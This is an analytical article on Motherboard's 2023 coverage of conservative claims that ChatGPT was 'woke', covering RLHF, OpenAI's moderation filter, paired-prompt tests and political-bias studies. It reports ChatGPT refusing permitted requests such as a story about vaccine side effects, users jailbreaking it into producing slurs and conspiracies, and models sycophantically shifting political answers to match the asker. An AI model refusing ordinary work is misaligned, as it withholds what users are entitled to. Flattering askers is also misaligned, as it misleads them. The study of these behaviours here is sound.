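# Chloe Xiang and Motherboard's reporting on claims that ChatGPT is "woke"

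## ChatGPT's refusals and the first complaints, to January 2023

Chloe Xiang covered artificial intelligence in 2023 for Motherboard, the technology site of the media company Vice. Early that year, American conservatives complained that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022, was "woke", their label for progressive bias. They said it refused right-wing requests and granted left-wing ones. Motherboard published several articles in response, in which researchers explained where a chatbot's answers come from and doubted that anyone could make them neutral.

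Matthew Gault, not Chloe Xiang, wrote the best-known of these articles, Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’*, of January 2023. National Review, the conservative magazine he was criticising, named him as the author the same day. Xiang's contributor page at Vice lists "The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia", a March 2023 report on critics of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and an article on OpenAI's secrecy about how it had built GPT-4. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce what its makers meant it to refuse.) Vice also ran pieces on Elon Musk's plan for a rival chatbot and on OpenAI's turn into a closed, for-profit company, which are safest to credit to Motherboard rather than to a particular writer.

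The dispute over "woke" AI was a small part of what Xiang covered. Her Vice page from that spring lists stories on an eating disorder helpline that replaced its staff with a chatbot, on striking screenwriters, and on OpenAI's proposal to Congress that the government license new models. By the summer, she was reporting for Vice on a $3 billion privacy suit against OpenAI and Microsoft and on Meta's Twitter rival. Many of the headlines are sceptical of the companies they cover. Harvard Review's short biographical note, *Chloe Xiang*, says she is a writer and photographer who founded Keke Magazine and has worked as a social media manager at The New Yorker.

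### How ChatGPT came to answer or refuse

ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. Its makers shaped its answers through two stages of training rather than by writing out its opinions as rules. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a post of 16 February responding to complaints about political bias, compares this process to training a dog. A separate program checked users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. A political slant, meaning a consistent lean of answers or refusals towards one side, could enter at either training stage or through the checking program.

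In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar and facts this way, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also picks up some of the biases in the text. If most of the pages that discuss a topic are friendly to it, the model will be more likely to produce friendly text about it, without anyone at the company having chosen that. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022.

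The second stage is fine-tuning, which teaches the model how to answer people. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from the chatbot by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, the company adjusted the chatbot so that its answers would score higher.

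OpenAI had developed the method on an earlier model, InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the details. Raters saw between four and nine answers to the same request and put them in order, which yields between six and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

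where *x* is the request, *y*<sub>w</sub> the answer that the rater preferred, *y*<sub>l</sub> the other answer, *r* the score, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Nothing in the formula separates a preference for clear prose from a preference for one side of a political argument. Whatever the raters reward consistently, the reward model learns to score highly, and the chatbot then carries it over to requests that no rater ever saw.

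OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as raters for InstructGPT. One selection test measured how often candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers on which texts were "sensitive", a category that explicitly included political material, and the rough pass mark was 75%. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money, only one person judged most of them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of its raters and, through the written instructions, those of the researchers. These figures describe InstructGPT. OpenAI said only that it trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with small differences in how it collected the data, so the ChatGPT raters may have been a different group.

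Refusals, in which the chatbot declines a request and usually gives a reason, were a more recent addition. InstructGPT mostly did what people asked, even when the request was harmful, because its raters were told during training to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues planned to teach later models to refuse, and warned that those models might also refuse innocent requests. By the time ChatGPT launched, OpenAI was presenting the ability to reject inappropriate requests as a feature.

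The instructions for raters told them to favour no political group, and OpenAI called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. The company also conceded that ChatGPT was refusing some requests it should have granted. In a USA Today report, *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said that OpenAI had trained the chatbot to avoid heated political topics and to take care over questions about marginalised or vulnerable groups. These aims conflict in American politics, since the second covers attacks on drag performers but not praise of them. A rater could follow both rules in good faith and still teach the model to refuse one side more often. This is an inference from how the training works, and OpenAI did not publish the ratings that would confirm it.

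The last component is the moderation filter, a separate program that flags or blocks requests and outputs in listed categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version. Its five main categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and none of them concerns politics or misinformation. But the hate category includes "derogatory stereotypes", and people disagree about which statements are stereotypes and which are political opinions. The paper cites an earlier finding that feminist and anti-racist activists differ systematically from ordinary crowd workers in how they label hate speech.

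The filter also made cruder mistakes. An early version classified the words "black women" alone as hateful with high confidence. Another model reacted to "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples to teach the filter that naming a group is not in itself hateful, which raised its average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, out of a maximum of 1. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Such errors affected anyone who wrote about these groups, including people who praised them, so they are poor evidence of a left-wing slant.

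The filter probably did not cause the refusals behind the most famous complaints. It computes scores and cannot write sentences, but the refusals that conservatives posted included explanations suited to the request. These explanations suggest that the refusals came from the chatbot itself, most likely because of its fine-tuning.

### Hochman's paired requests

Nate Hochman, a staff writer at National Review, set off the dispute with a blog post titled *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. Hochman had seen a tweet by Tim Meads of the Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, about ChatGPT's refusal to write a story in which Donald Trump won the 2020 election. Another user had found that the chatbot would describe a victory for Hillary Clinton over Trump, who had beaten her in 2016. Hochman tried both requests, got similar results, and went on to others. His method was to compare paired requests, which differed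 only in the political side they favoured.

| Story that ChatGPT refused | Reason it gave | Story that it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Drag queen story hour is bad for children | The story would be "harmful" | Drag queen story hour is good for children |
| Trump beats Joe Biden in 2020 | The event did not happen, and the story would rest on false information | Clinton beats Trump |
| Trump lost because of voter fraud | Misinformation about fraud undermines democracy | Stacey Abrams, a Democrat, lost the 2018 race for governor of Georgia because of voter suppression |
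| Joe Biden is corrupt | Inappropriate and inaccurate, as Biden is a public figure | Trump is corrupt |

The pair of drag queen prompts spread most widely. Stealth Optional, a technology site, quoted the tweet in which Hochman described changing the word "bad" to "good". IT World Canada also reported that, after the change, ChatGPT wrote a long story about a drag queen named Glitter who taught children about inclusion.

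Some of Hochman's requests had no left-wing counterpart. ChatGPT declined to write about coronavirus vaccines having negative side effects, on the grounds that this would spread misinformation. Vaccines do have side effects, so that refusal was a mistake regardless of its politics. ChatGPT also declined to write a story about water that turns frogs gay, a favourite theme of the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. Hochman wrote that not all of the ideas were correct or deserving, and that his complaint was about the double standard. Several later rebuttals missed this and argued only that the refused claims were false.

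The drag queen and corruption pairs are better evidence than the election pairs, which change more than the name. The drag queen pair changes only one word. The corruption pair changes only one name, and the reason for sparing Biden, that he was a public figure, applied equally to Trump.

 

In *Conservatives Furious, Claiming ChatGPT Has “Gone Woke”*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré argued that the two stories differ in context. False claims about the 2020 result were part of an ongoing political campaign that had damaged democracy and cost lives, while no such movement supported the fiction of a Clinton presidency. Harrison Dupré acknowledged that one might object to a chatbot writing any false election story. The argument is a good reason for caution, but it does not explain the corruption pair.

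Hochman's results could also have been due to chance. At launch OpenAI warned that ChatGPT's answers could change when a user reworded a prompt slightly or tried the same one again. A pair of requests that produced one refusal and one story might produce the reverse the next day. Hochman got the same result as other users for the election pair, but for most of the other requests he reported only one answer. Showing a consistent slant takes many pairs and many repetitions, and he had few of either.

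Other conservatives soon ran their own trials on Twitter. According to Vice, they reported that ChatGPT would tell a joke about a man but not about a woman, flagged content related to gender, and refused to answer questions about Mohammed. Of these complaints, only the flagging sounds like the moderation filter at work. In February, *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* added that ChatGPT would not write a poem on Trump's positive attributes but praised Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Cohen and Toch (2026), in *Hijacking algorithmic bias*, later studied such home-made "experiments" from February to June 2023. They describe conservatives taking over the language of algorithmic bias, the term researchers use for systematic errors or unequal treatment by a computer system that disadvantage a group of people.

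### Gault's article and Hochman's reply

Gault's article for Motherboard centered on the same term. Gault wrote that researchers had warned for years that machine learning systems were biased, and that conservatives had now taken up the subject but focused on the wrong bias. Systems that learn from people's online conversations absorb prejudice against minorities. In Gault's account, the refusals that annoyed Hochman came from long efforts to correct for that prejudice, which meant blocking some outputs.

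This explanation covers about half of the examples. A model trained to protect vulnerable groups might well refuse to write the jokes about women or the story about drag queens. But the explanation doesn't fit the stories about Biden's corruption or Trump's victory, since neither Biden nor the Democratic Party is a minority in need of protection. A rule against falsehood is a more likely source of those refusals. For InstructGPT's final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to mark down false claims and conspiracy theories, and gave as an example the false claim that Hillary Clinton had been to prison. A model trained this way could easily mistake a request for fiction for a request to assert something untrue. Gault did not say why it would make this mistake more for one party's fictions than the other's.

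Gault's two experts made different arguments. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington who studies the design of technology, rejected the idea of neutrality. Keyes said OpenAI had tried to build one system that would work for everyone everywhere and was finding out that this is impossible. Anyone who builds anything, Keyes argued, has to choose whom it will serve and whose values it will represent, and in this case the answer was "apparently 'not the far-right.'" Keyes did not claim to know how the choice had come about. The answers might be the chatbot's raw output, or its developers might have intervened to avoid another Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post racist and homophobic tweets. Either way, Keyes thought such choices were unavoidable and necessary. Keyes added that the belief that technology can be free of values is convenient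 for the powerful, who can then treat the systems they like as a plain reflection of the world.

Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics and International Affairs, doubted the evidence, saying the complaints were anecdotes. A chatbot will respond to anything, so a user can keep asking until it confirms what the user already believes. Michel also feared the complaints would distract from systems that do measurable harm to disadvantaged groups. Gault gave the example of facial recognition, which police use to identify suspects and which had wrongly identified innocent Black men in several cases. Both experts objected to describing the chatbot as if it held political views of its own.

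Michel was right about the examples from Hochman and Twitter, which users had picked out to share. But a matched pair of requests is a better anecdote than a lone refusal, because the second request shows that the chatbot would write that kind of story. The worry about distraction concerns priorities. A wrongful arrest is plainly worse than a refused story about drag queens, but ChatGPT could still have had a slant.

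Hochman replied in National Review within hours. He began by listing what critics had told him over the previous two weeks: that he had manipulated the chatbot or faked his screenshots, that the matter was silly, that reality has a liberal bias, and that his requests were hate speech. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, had been the bluntest, saying that ChatGPT was not left-wing and Hochman was simply wrong. Hochman took the critics to be saying that the bias did not exist, did not matter, or was a good thing.

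Hochman argued that Gault had held more than one of these positions at once. The article mocked the notion that ChatGPT had gone woke, then explained that developers block outputs on purpose to prevent harm. In Hochman's paraphrase, the system had once been biased against the good guys, and its makers were now working to bias it against the bad guys. The charge is partly fair, since Gault never denied that ChatGPT treated the paired requests differently and instead defended the reason for it. But defending the blocking of harmful output amounts to admitting partisanship only if one already accepts that "harm" is a cover for left-wing opinion, which was the point in dispute.

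Hochman based his own case that it was a cover on a question that divides Americans. ChatGPT had told him that "Transgender women are women", as if the matter were settled. He cited three Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans who said that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman rose from 54% in 2017 to 56% in 2021 and 60% in May 2022, when 38% disagreed. He argued that a chatbot that millions might come to rely on for information was taking the minority's side in an open argument by decree. He granted Gault's premise that AI systems reflect what goes into them and cannot be truly neutral on values, but he wanted an open, democratic discussion of which values to build in.

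Neither Hochman nor Keyes believed a chatbot could be neutral. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also told USA Today that neutrality was impossible, and said OpenAI had "overcorrected" to the left. Ouyang and colleagues had written, months before ChatGPT existed, that no one can train a system to suit everybody's preferences at once. Hochman and Keyes disagreed over whose values should count. Keyes accepted that a system would shut some people out, and did not regret that the far right was among them. Hochman wanted the views of ordinary Americans to carry weight in proportion to their numbers. His polls give some indication of what that would mean on gender, but they do not help with the stories about Biden and Trump, where he wanted equal treatment whatever the majority thought. He also did not say how a national majority should bind a private company whose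 raters, at least for InstructGPT, came mostly from outside the United States.

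## Motherboard's reports of February and March 2023

Motherboard published four more articles on the subject in February and March. It kept to Gault's explanation that ChatGPT refused some requests because its makers were restraining prejudice it had learned from its training text. The complaints had shifted from refused stories to moral puzzles and then to Elon Musk's plan for a rival chatbot. Vice lists only the last of the four articles on Xiang's page.

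### The slur hypothetical

In early February, Aaron Sibarium, a reporter for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted ChatGPT's answer to a moral puzzle. *People are mad ChatGPT isn’t falling for their absurd hypotheticals*, Goforth's report for the Daily Dot, describes the scenario. A nuclear bomb is about to kill millions, and the one person who knows about it can disarm it only by saying a racial slur aloud. Nobody will hear, and there is no way to evacuate the area or alert the authorities. ChatGPT answered that saying the slur was not morally acceptable. Two versions of the answer circulated. In both, ChatGPT called the decision difficult but opposed saying the slur, and in one it suggested looking for another way to disarm the bomb, "even if it seems unlikely to succeed". The Daily Dot tried the question and got a similar answer.

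Liv Boeree, a Twitter user, wrote that the exchange captured what people mean when they worry about "woke institutional capture". Musk responded "Concerning" on 6 February, according to AlterNet. When the journalist Matt Binder drew attention to it, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro told him he must be "either illiterate or morally illiterate" not to see what was wrong with treating avoiding a slur as more important than saving millions of lives.

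Motherboard's response in Vice, *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word*, was mostly scornful but made two arguments. The first was that the chatbot's reply has no real consequences, since it predicts the next word in a sentence and no computer will ever be in a position to stop a nuclear war by uttering a slur. The second, which Gault had also made, was that AI such as police facial recognition already hurts people. Motherboard found it worrying that famous pundits and billionaires were angrier about the imaginary nuclear scenario than about these existing harms.

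The headline fits some of the scenarios, in which the chatbot itself had to say the word, but not the one Goforth described, which asked whether a person may say the slur. ChatGPT could have answered "yes" without writing anything offensive. Motherboard attributed the refusal to the tools that suppress racist output. Those tools explain why a chatbot won't write slurs, but not why it would answer an ethical question badly. Fine-tuning is the more likely cause. If raters consistently marked down slurs and excuses for slurs, the model would have learned to condemn them everywhere, even in a case where almost anyone would make an exception. OpenAI's moderation filter made a similar mistake when it scored the words "black women" as hateful.

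Some writers thought the answer revealed nothing about the chatbot's ethics. National Review's *Why You Can’t Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What* quoted a phrase from one reply, "even in a hypothetical scenario like the one described", and interpreted it as a refusal to play a rhetorical game. A friend of the writer's added that the chatbot "lives" in a world of pure discourse, where only speech can do harm. Zeeshan Aleem of MSNBC argued that ChatGPT is a very sophisticated autocomplete and cannot reason morally. These are good reasons not to treat the reply as predicting what a machine in charge of a bomb would do.

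The reply was still not a good one. People ask chatbots for advice, and the advice here was to let millions die rather than say a word that nobody would hear. Outside the Beltway, a politics blog, said the reply took deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules rather than by results, "to an absurd extreme", and supposed that Martin Luther King would have said the word without hesitating. The scenario's absurdity also makes it a useful test, because the question is easy. On a hard moral question, a strange answer might reflect a reasonable disagreement. Several people got the same result, so it is also better supported than most of Hochman's examples.

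The scenario did expose a flaw in how ChatGPT's answers weighed harms, because one consideration could outweigh all the others, whatever the stakes. The harm that facial recognition does elsewhere doesn't change that. But the scenario is weak evidence of a political slant, because nobody tested whether ChatGPT was just as rigid about an act that offends conservatives, such as burning a flag or insulting a religion, in the same bomb scenario.

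### The users who got round the restrictions

Later that week, Motherboard reported in Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* that users had got round ChatGPT's restrictions and made it produce slurs, conspiracy theories and endorsements of discrimination. One user told Motherboard that he disliked the "sociopolitical biases" built into the chatbot, and that getting round the restrictions made it easier to show those biases to other people.

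Motherboard replied that these biases were the effect of moderation tools, which stopped the model from promoting hate and conspiracies. It wrote that the chatbot "has simply been prevented from lying" and from harming marginalised communities. This claims too much, because ChatGPT often made things up. In Hot Air's *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness* (2023), a conservative blogger described asking it for five books on an obscure subject and finding that the first two did not exist. A ban on lies and hate also does not explain why ChatGPT had written Hochman a story about a corrupt Trump but not one about a corrupt Biden.

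The user's reasoning also has a gap. Getting forbidden material out of a chatbot proves that it has restrictions, which OpenAI had never hidden. To show that the restrictions lean left, he would have needed to show that they blocked right-wing material more often than equivalent left-wing material. Much of what Motherboard listed does not help show that. The examples included a call to replace democracy with a dictatorship and a story about a secret society that creates a virus to control the population, and a company might want to block both whatever its politics.

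Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that safety measures added after training are "inherently limited" because it is hard to stop a model trained on biased and abusive text from reproducing some of it. Other researchers were trying to build training data without the abuse, but this takes far more work and money. Jernite described a choice of values between prioritizing impressive outputs that a company can sell and prioritizing a model trained from the beginning to be helpful and safe.

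The leaks Motherboard had just reported support the first half of the argument. The second half may be right about safety, but it offers little to someone who distrusts OpenAI's politics. A company that cleans its training text still has to decide what counts as abuse or bias. It makes that decision earlier and less visibly, since users can see a refusal and post it on Twitter but cannot see which pages the company left out.

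### Musk's "Based AI"

At the end of February, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Musk was recruiting researchers to build an alternative to ChatGPT. Motherboard made its fullest case against the word "woke" in its article about the plan, *‘Just Another Hype Cycle’*.

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. Motherboard attributed his departure to disagreements over the company's direction, and The Decoder to a conflict of interest with Tesla, his car company, which also researches AI. In December 2022, after a user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to turn off ChatGPT's "woke settings", Musk wrote that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. He also wrote that OpenAI had begun as an open, non-profit counterweight to Google but was now a closed company "effectively controlled by Microsoft". Motherboard agreed that OpenAI had moved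 far from its founding principles.

In the Time article *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI*, Perrigo (2023) writes that "based" started as hip hop slang praising people who are true to themselves. Right-wing forums then adopted it to praise those who voice controversial opinions. The name "Based AI" came from a post by Musk that was a joke, or close to one. On 19 February, he posted "BasedAI" in response to news that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had compared a reporter to Hitler. Fortune (2023) found it unclear why he approved of this. Nine days later, he posted a cartoon in which a dog labelled "Based AI" chases off "Woke AI" and "Closed AI" with a baseball bat.

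Igor Babuschkin, the only named recruit, had just left Google's DeepMind and described the project differently from Musk. He told The Information that it aimed to improve models' reasoning and "factualness" and make their answers more trustworthy, and that having fewer safeguards was not the objective. Babuschkin had not yet signed a contract, and the project had no concrete plans for a product, so it was too early to tell from his account or Musk's posts what the chatbot would be like. Motherboard's headline, which said that Musk was building it because ChatGPT was too woke, was a fair reading of his posts. The article also reported Babuschkin's denial and noted that nobody had yet said what "trustworthy" would mean.

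That word mattered because Musk treated wokeness and falsehood as the same fault. Perrigo thought Musk was conflating two problems, since language models often state falsehoods with confidence, but the work of making them less racist and sexist is largely separate. Perrigo was mostly right, though the two problems overlap. The Daily Beast reported that Musk had warned of the "great danger in training an AI to lie" after ChatGPT refused to argue in favour of fossil fuels. Refusing to make an argument is not lying, but it can leave a user less well informed, as when ChatGPT would not tell Hochman a story about vaccines having side effects.

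#### Luccioni on the word "woke"

Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Motherboard that asking which chatbot is more woke is pointless because "woke" is a very subjective term. She also said that the label treats the model as a person, when it is essentially parroting its training data. Tanya Goodin, an AI ethicist, similarly objected in the Daily Beast that calling ChatGPT woke suggests it is sentient and might lead people to distrust even simple facts it gives them.

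Both of Luccioni's points about the word "woke" are true, but neither answers the complaint. Two people who disagree about what the word means can still count how often a chatbot refuses each half of a paired request. The blogger at Hot Air also accepted that ChatGPT has no opinions, but he still complained of bias, which he attributed to the people who had chosen its training text and, "far more importantly", to those who had graded its answers. Describing ChatGPT's output as "parroting" leaves out these graders, yet OpenAI would not have needed fine-tuning if training text alone determined what ChatGPT wrote.

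Luccioni's remaining objection gave the article its title. She argued that if Musk only rebuilt ChatGPT with a few tweaks, on the same sort of data, he would add nothing to the world and would cause at least as much carbon pollution and exploitation of workers from poorer countries. "For me, it's just another hype cycle kind of thing," she said. Her objection assumes that Musk would change little, but Babuschkin was promising better reasoning. It also applies equally to Google and Baidu, which were then building their own chatbots.

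#### The torture example

To show that ChatGPT still produced prejudiced answers, Motherboard reported that it had endorsed torturing North Koreans, Syrians, Iranians and Sudanese in an answer to one user, and had told another that torturing white Americans was "a big no-no". The Intercept (2022) traced the first example, which Motherboard had already used in its article on jailbreaks, to Steven Piantadosi, who studies computation and language at the University of California, Berkeley. On 4 December 2022 he had asked ChatGPT to write a program that would determine whether a person should be tortured, and the program returned "yes" for people from certain countries.

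The request assumed that some people should be tortured and left ChatGPT to fill in the criteria, so the answer is not quite the same as telling someone that Syrians should be tortured. But ChatGPT could have used criteria other than nationality. The Intercept's reporter then asked for code to decide which air travellers were a security risk, and got a scoring system that gave 3 to a made-up American who had visited Syria and Iraq and 4 to a made-up Syrian, "Ali Mohammad". Sometimes ChatGPT refused, calling such a program discriminatory, and then wrote the same program when he asked again.

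Motherboard was right that the safeguards had not removed the prejudice, and conservatives who thought the chatbot's views were entirely progressive were wrong. But the example doesn't show that ChatGPT had no left-wing slant in ordinary conversation. Pretraining could have left it with crude associations between nationality and terrorism, and fine-tuning could have hidden them behind progressive answers in conversation but not when a user asked for code. Piantadosi said that people choose the data and the training methods, so the outputs reflect the companies' choices, a conclusion the blogger at Hot Air could also have accepted.

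#### Keyes on ChatGPT's politics

Os Keyes, whom Gault had quoted in January, went further than Luccioni in a comment that Motherboard added after publication. Keyes agreed that ChatGPT was political, but because of the business behind it rather than its answers. Keyes said OpenAI and similar projects advance a world in which "vast, monolithic hubs of centralized computing power" replace a great many jobs, bringing more automation, insecure work and unemployment, and a narrower view of the world. In Keyes's view, a system isn't left-wing just because it won't shout racial slurs. Keyes called it "disenfranchisement with a smile" and argued that such a world also suits Musk, since it promises more of the conditions that made him rich and powerful.

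The argument is a useful reminder that a chatbot's politics involve more than its opinions on drag queens, but it does not show that ChatGPT's answers were even-handed. A company can concentrate wealth and also sell a product whose answers lean progressive, and a conservative might object to both. Keyes and Musk were closer on the concentration of power than the article suggested, because Musk's complaint about Microsoft was also about who controls the technology. But Musk's remedy was to start another AI company, which would do nothing about the automation and insecure work that Keyes described.

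Rumman Chowdhury, whom Musk had fired as head of AI ethics at Twitter, told Time that Musk's intent was "purely ideological and political". She saw no good business reason for the plan and warned against assuming that he would do what he said. But according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), Musk had formed a company, X.AI Corp., on 9 March, and by April was calling the planned chatbot TruthGPT. The company eventually released it as Grok.

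### Albert's question

Xiang's own article, *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, appeared in Vice later in March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had kept the model's training data, training method and architecture private. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington who collected jailbreaks, told Xiang he was worried about a future model, not bad words. He feared that companies would decide such a model's values behind closed doors, leaving outsiders unable to discern them. "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" he asked. If the company was going to decide, he wanted it to be specific about its values and take more input from the public.

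Albert didn't say whether those values leaned left or right, and his demand for transparency applies either way. Hochman had asked for much the same thing in January, an open discussion of which values to build in. Motherboard's earlier articles had mostly treated the conservatives' complaint as a request for permission to be racist. Xiang treated the same question as reasonable, perhaps because Albert hadn't used the word "woke". Transparency would also have helped with the factual dispute, because outsiders with the raters' instructions and a sample of their rankings could have checked whether the raters had penalized one side's requests more than the other's.

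### Cohen and Toch on "discourse hijacking"

Conservatives kept testing ChatGPT through the spring, and Cohen and Toch later examined what they posted on Twitter, now X, between February and June 2023. They analysed the themes in posts that had drawn a lot of engagement and carried out a digital ethnography, which means closely observing how people on the platform talked. Choosing posts by engagement shows what spread, but it probably favours jokes and outrage over patient argument. An earlier study, *ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024), identified five topics in 368,359 tweets.

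Academics wrote many of the viral posts, and their ideas about fairness and representation shaped the wider discussion. Conservatives borrowed the posts' logic of comparing how a system treats different groups. They applied it to the perceived unfair treatment of right-wing positions and, as Tel Aviv University's summary of the study, *New paper in Information, Communication & Society*, puts it, of "well, mostly Trump". Cohen and Toch found that conservatives also differed in style, with mocking and playful posts and coordinated action on the platform.

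They call this "discourse hijacking". They argue that the idea of algorithmic bias grew out of liberal values, and that liberal critics use it to expose structural inequality and imbalances of power. They say conservative critics often disregard power and complain instead of bias against groups that are already dominant.

The part about power is hard to accept without qualification as a description of what conservatives wrote. Hochman's reply to Gault in National Review (2023) is almost entirely about power. He warned of "progressive hegemony over these new, massively powerful technologies" and of AI's "techno-political power", and "hegemony" is a common term in critical theory. His essay appeared in a magazine in January, so it lies outside the study's period and platform. But *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado 2023), a March paper for the conservative Manhattan Institute, falls within the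 period. In it, David Rozado uses the term "algorithmic bias" and fears that chatbots will have "an enormous amount of power to shape human perceptions" and so manipulate behaviour. On Twitter, Boeree's phrase "institutional capture" was a claim about who controls institutions, and Musk's complaint about Microsoft concerned control of OpenAI.

Cohen and Toch have a better case if "power" means the standing of social groups. A critic in their liberal tradition thinks an insult to a poor minority is worse than the same insult to a rich majority, because of the history and inequality behind it. Rozado makes no such allowance and regards treating groups differently as, in most cases, "deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies". Hochman appealed to the size of the majority that shared his view of gender, which is nearly the opposite of appealing on behalf of the weak. These writers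 cared much more about the power of whoever builds the chatbot than about inequality among the people it describes.

Even so, "disregard" assumes an answer to the disputed question of who is dominant. Rozado argued that ChatGPT's training data probably came largely from news organisations and universities, whose professional staff mostly lean left. On that view, conservatives were the weaker party in this setting, whatever their position in the country. "Hijacking" also implies that the concept of algorithmic bias belonged to someone, but Rozado's definition does not reserve it for minorities. Conservatives were entitled to use it if ChatGPT's treatment of them was both systematic and unfair, which a collection of viral posts could not establish.

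## What tests of chatbots' political slant have found

A hypothetical example illustrates Michel's point about anecdotes. Suppose 200 people each try ten paired requests on a chatbot that has no political slant but refuses 2% of requests at random. The chance that it refuses only the conservative request in a pair is 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96%, so this will happen in about 39 of the 2,000 pairs. It will refuse only the other request in about 39 more. If people share only the first kind, Twitter will have about 39 genuine screenshots that seem to show bias against conservatives.

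Repeating each request would help rule out chance. A chatbot that randomly refuses 2% of the time will refuse the same request three times in a row only about eight times in a million, so a consistent refusal needs another explanation. It would also help to choose the pairs in advance and count the lopsided ones in both directions. If refusals were random, 78 lopsided pairs should split about 39 to 39, give or take nine. A split of 60 to 18 would be very hard to explain by chance.

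### Rozado's tests

Rozado tested ChatGPT more systematically than Hochman did. For his Manhattan Institute paper, he gave the 9 January 2023 version 15 political orientation tests, quizzes that sort people by their answers on subjects such as economic policy and civil liberties. He typed every question into the chat window and entered ChatGPT's replies in the online quiz. Fourteen results were left-leaning and one was moderate, and repeat runs gave similar results. ChatGPT's replies favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, more immigration and legal marijuana, and opposed the death penalty. When asked directly about its politics, it mostly answered that it had none.

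His test of OpenAI's moderation filter was closer to the count described above. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make thousands of insults, and aimed the same ones at different groups. The filter was much more likely to flag an insult as hateful when it was about women than about men. It also flagged insults to liberals more often than the same insults to conservatives, and insults to Democrats more often than to Republicans. Other templates and word lists gave similar results.

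Motherboard's explanation about restraining prejudice fits the result for women but not those for the parties. Rozado also found that the filter gave little protection to the old, the poor or the less educated. But the filter probably did not cause the refusals that conservatives were posting.

Rozado also showed that fine-tuning can change a model's politics cheaply. He trained a model related to ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers, some of them inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. The computing cost less than $300. The resulting "RightWingGPT" consistently scored right of centre on quizzes that he had kept out of the training. In a later study, which Mind Matters (2024) described, he compared models before and after training them towards chosen political positions. The models shifted dramatically, and the training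 again took only modest computing and a small amount of text. These experiments show that fine-tuning can produce a slant, but not whether OpenAI's fine-tuning produced ChatGPT's.

### The objection to questionnaires

Few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", and a model's choice may depend on how the question is put. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass, a popular quiz, to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages. The 300 set-ups varied the instructions, the answer format, the order of the options and other details. Most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected their results. Chatterjee also told models to adopt political roles and found that the effects on other work varied with the task and the dataset, so a model's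 quiz result was not a simple guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Chatbots' political slant also depends on who the asker says they are. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three political questionnaires. With no information about the asker, all six leaned left. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and added a sentence before each in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell from 70–77%, depending on the model, to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. On their main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the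 left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treated an anonymous asker as somebody who wanted left-wing answers. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they had the models guess what the asker wanted to hear. When given no identity for the asker, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Most also described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. If they are right, the questionnaires measure sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they seem to want to hear, as well as any political lean in the models themselves.

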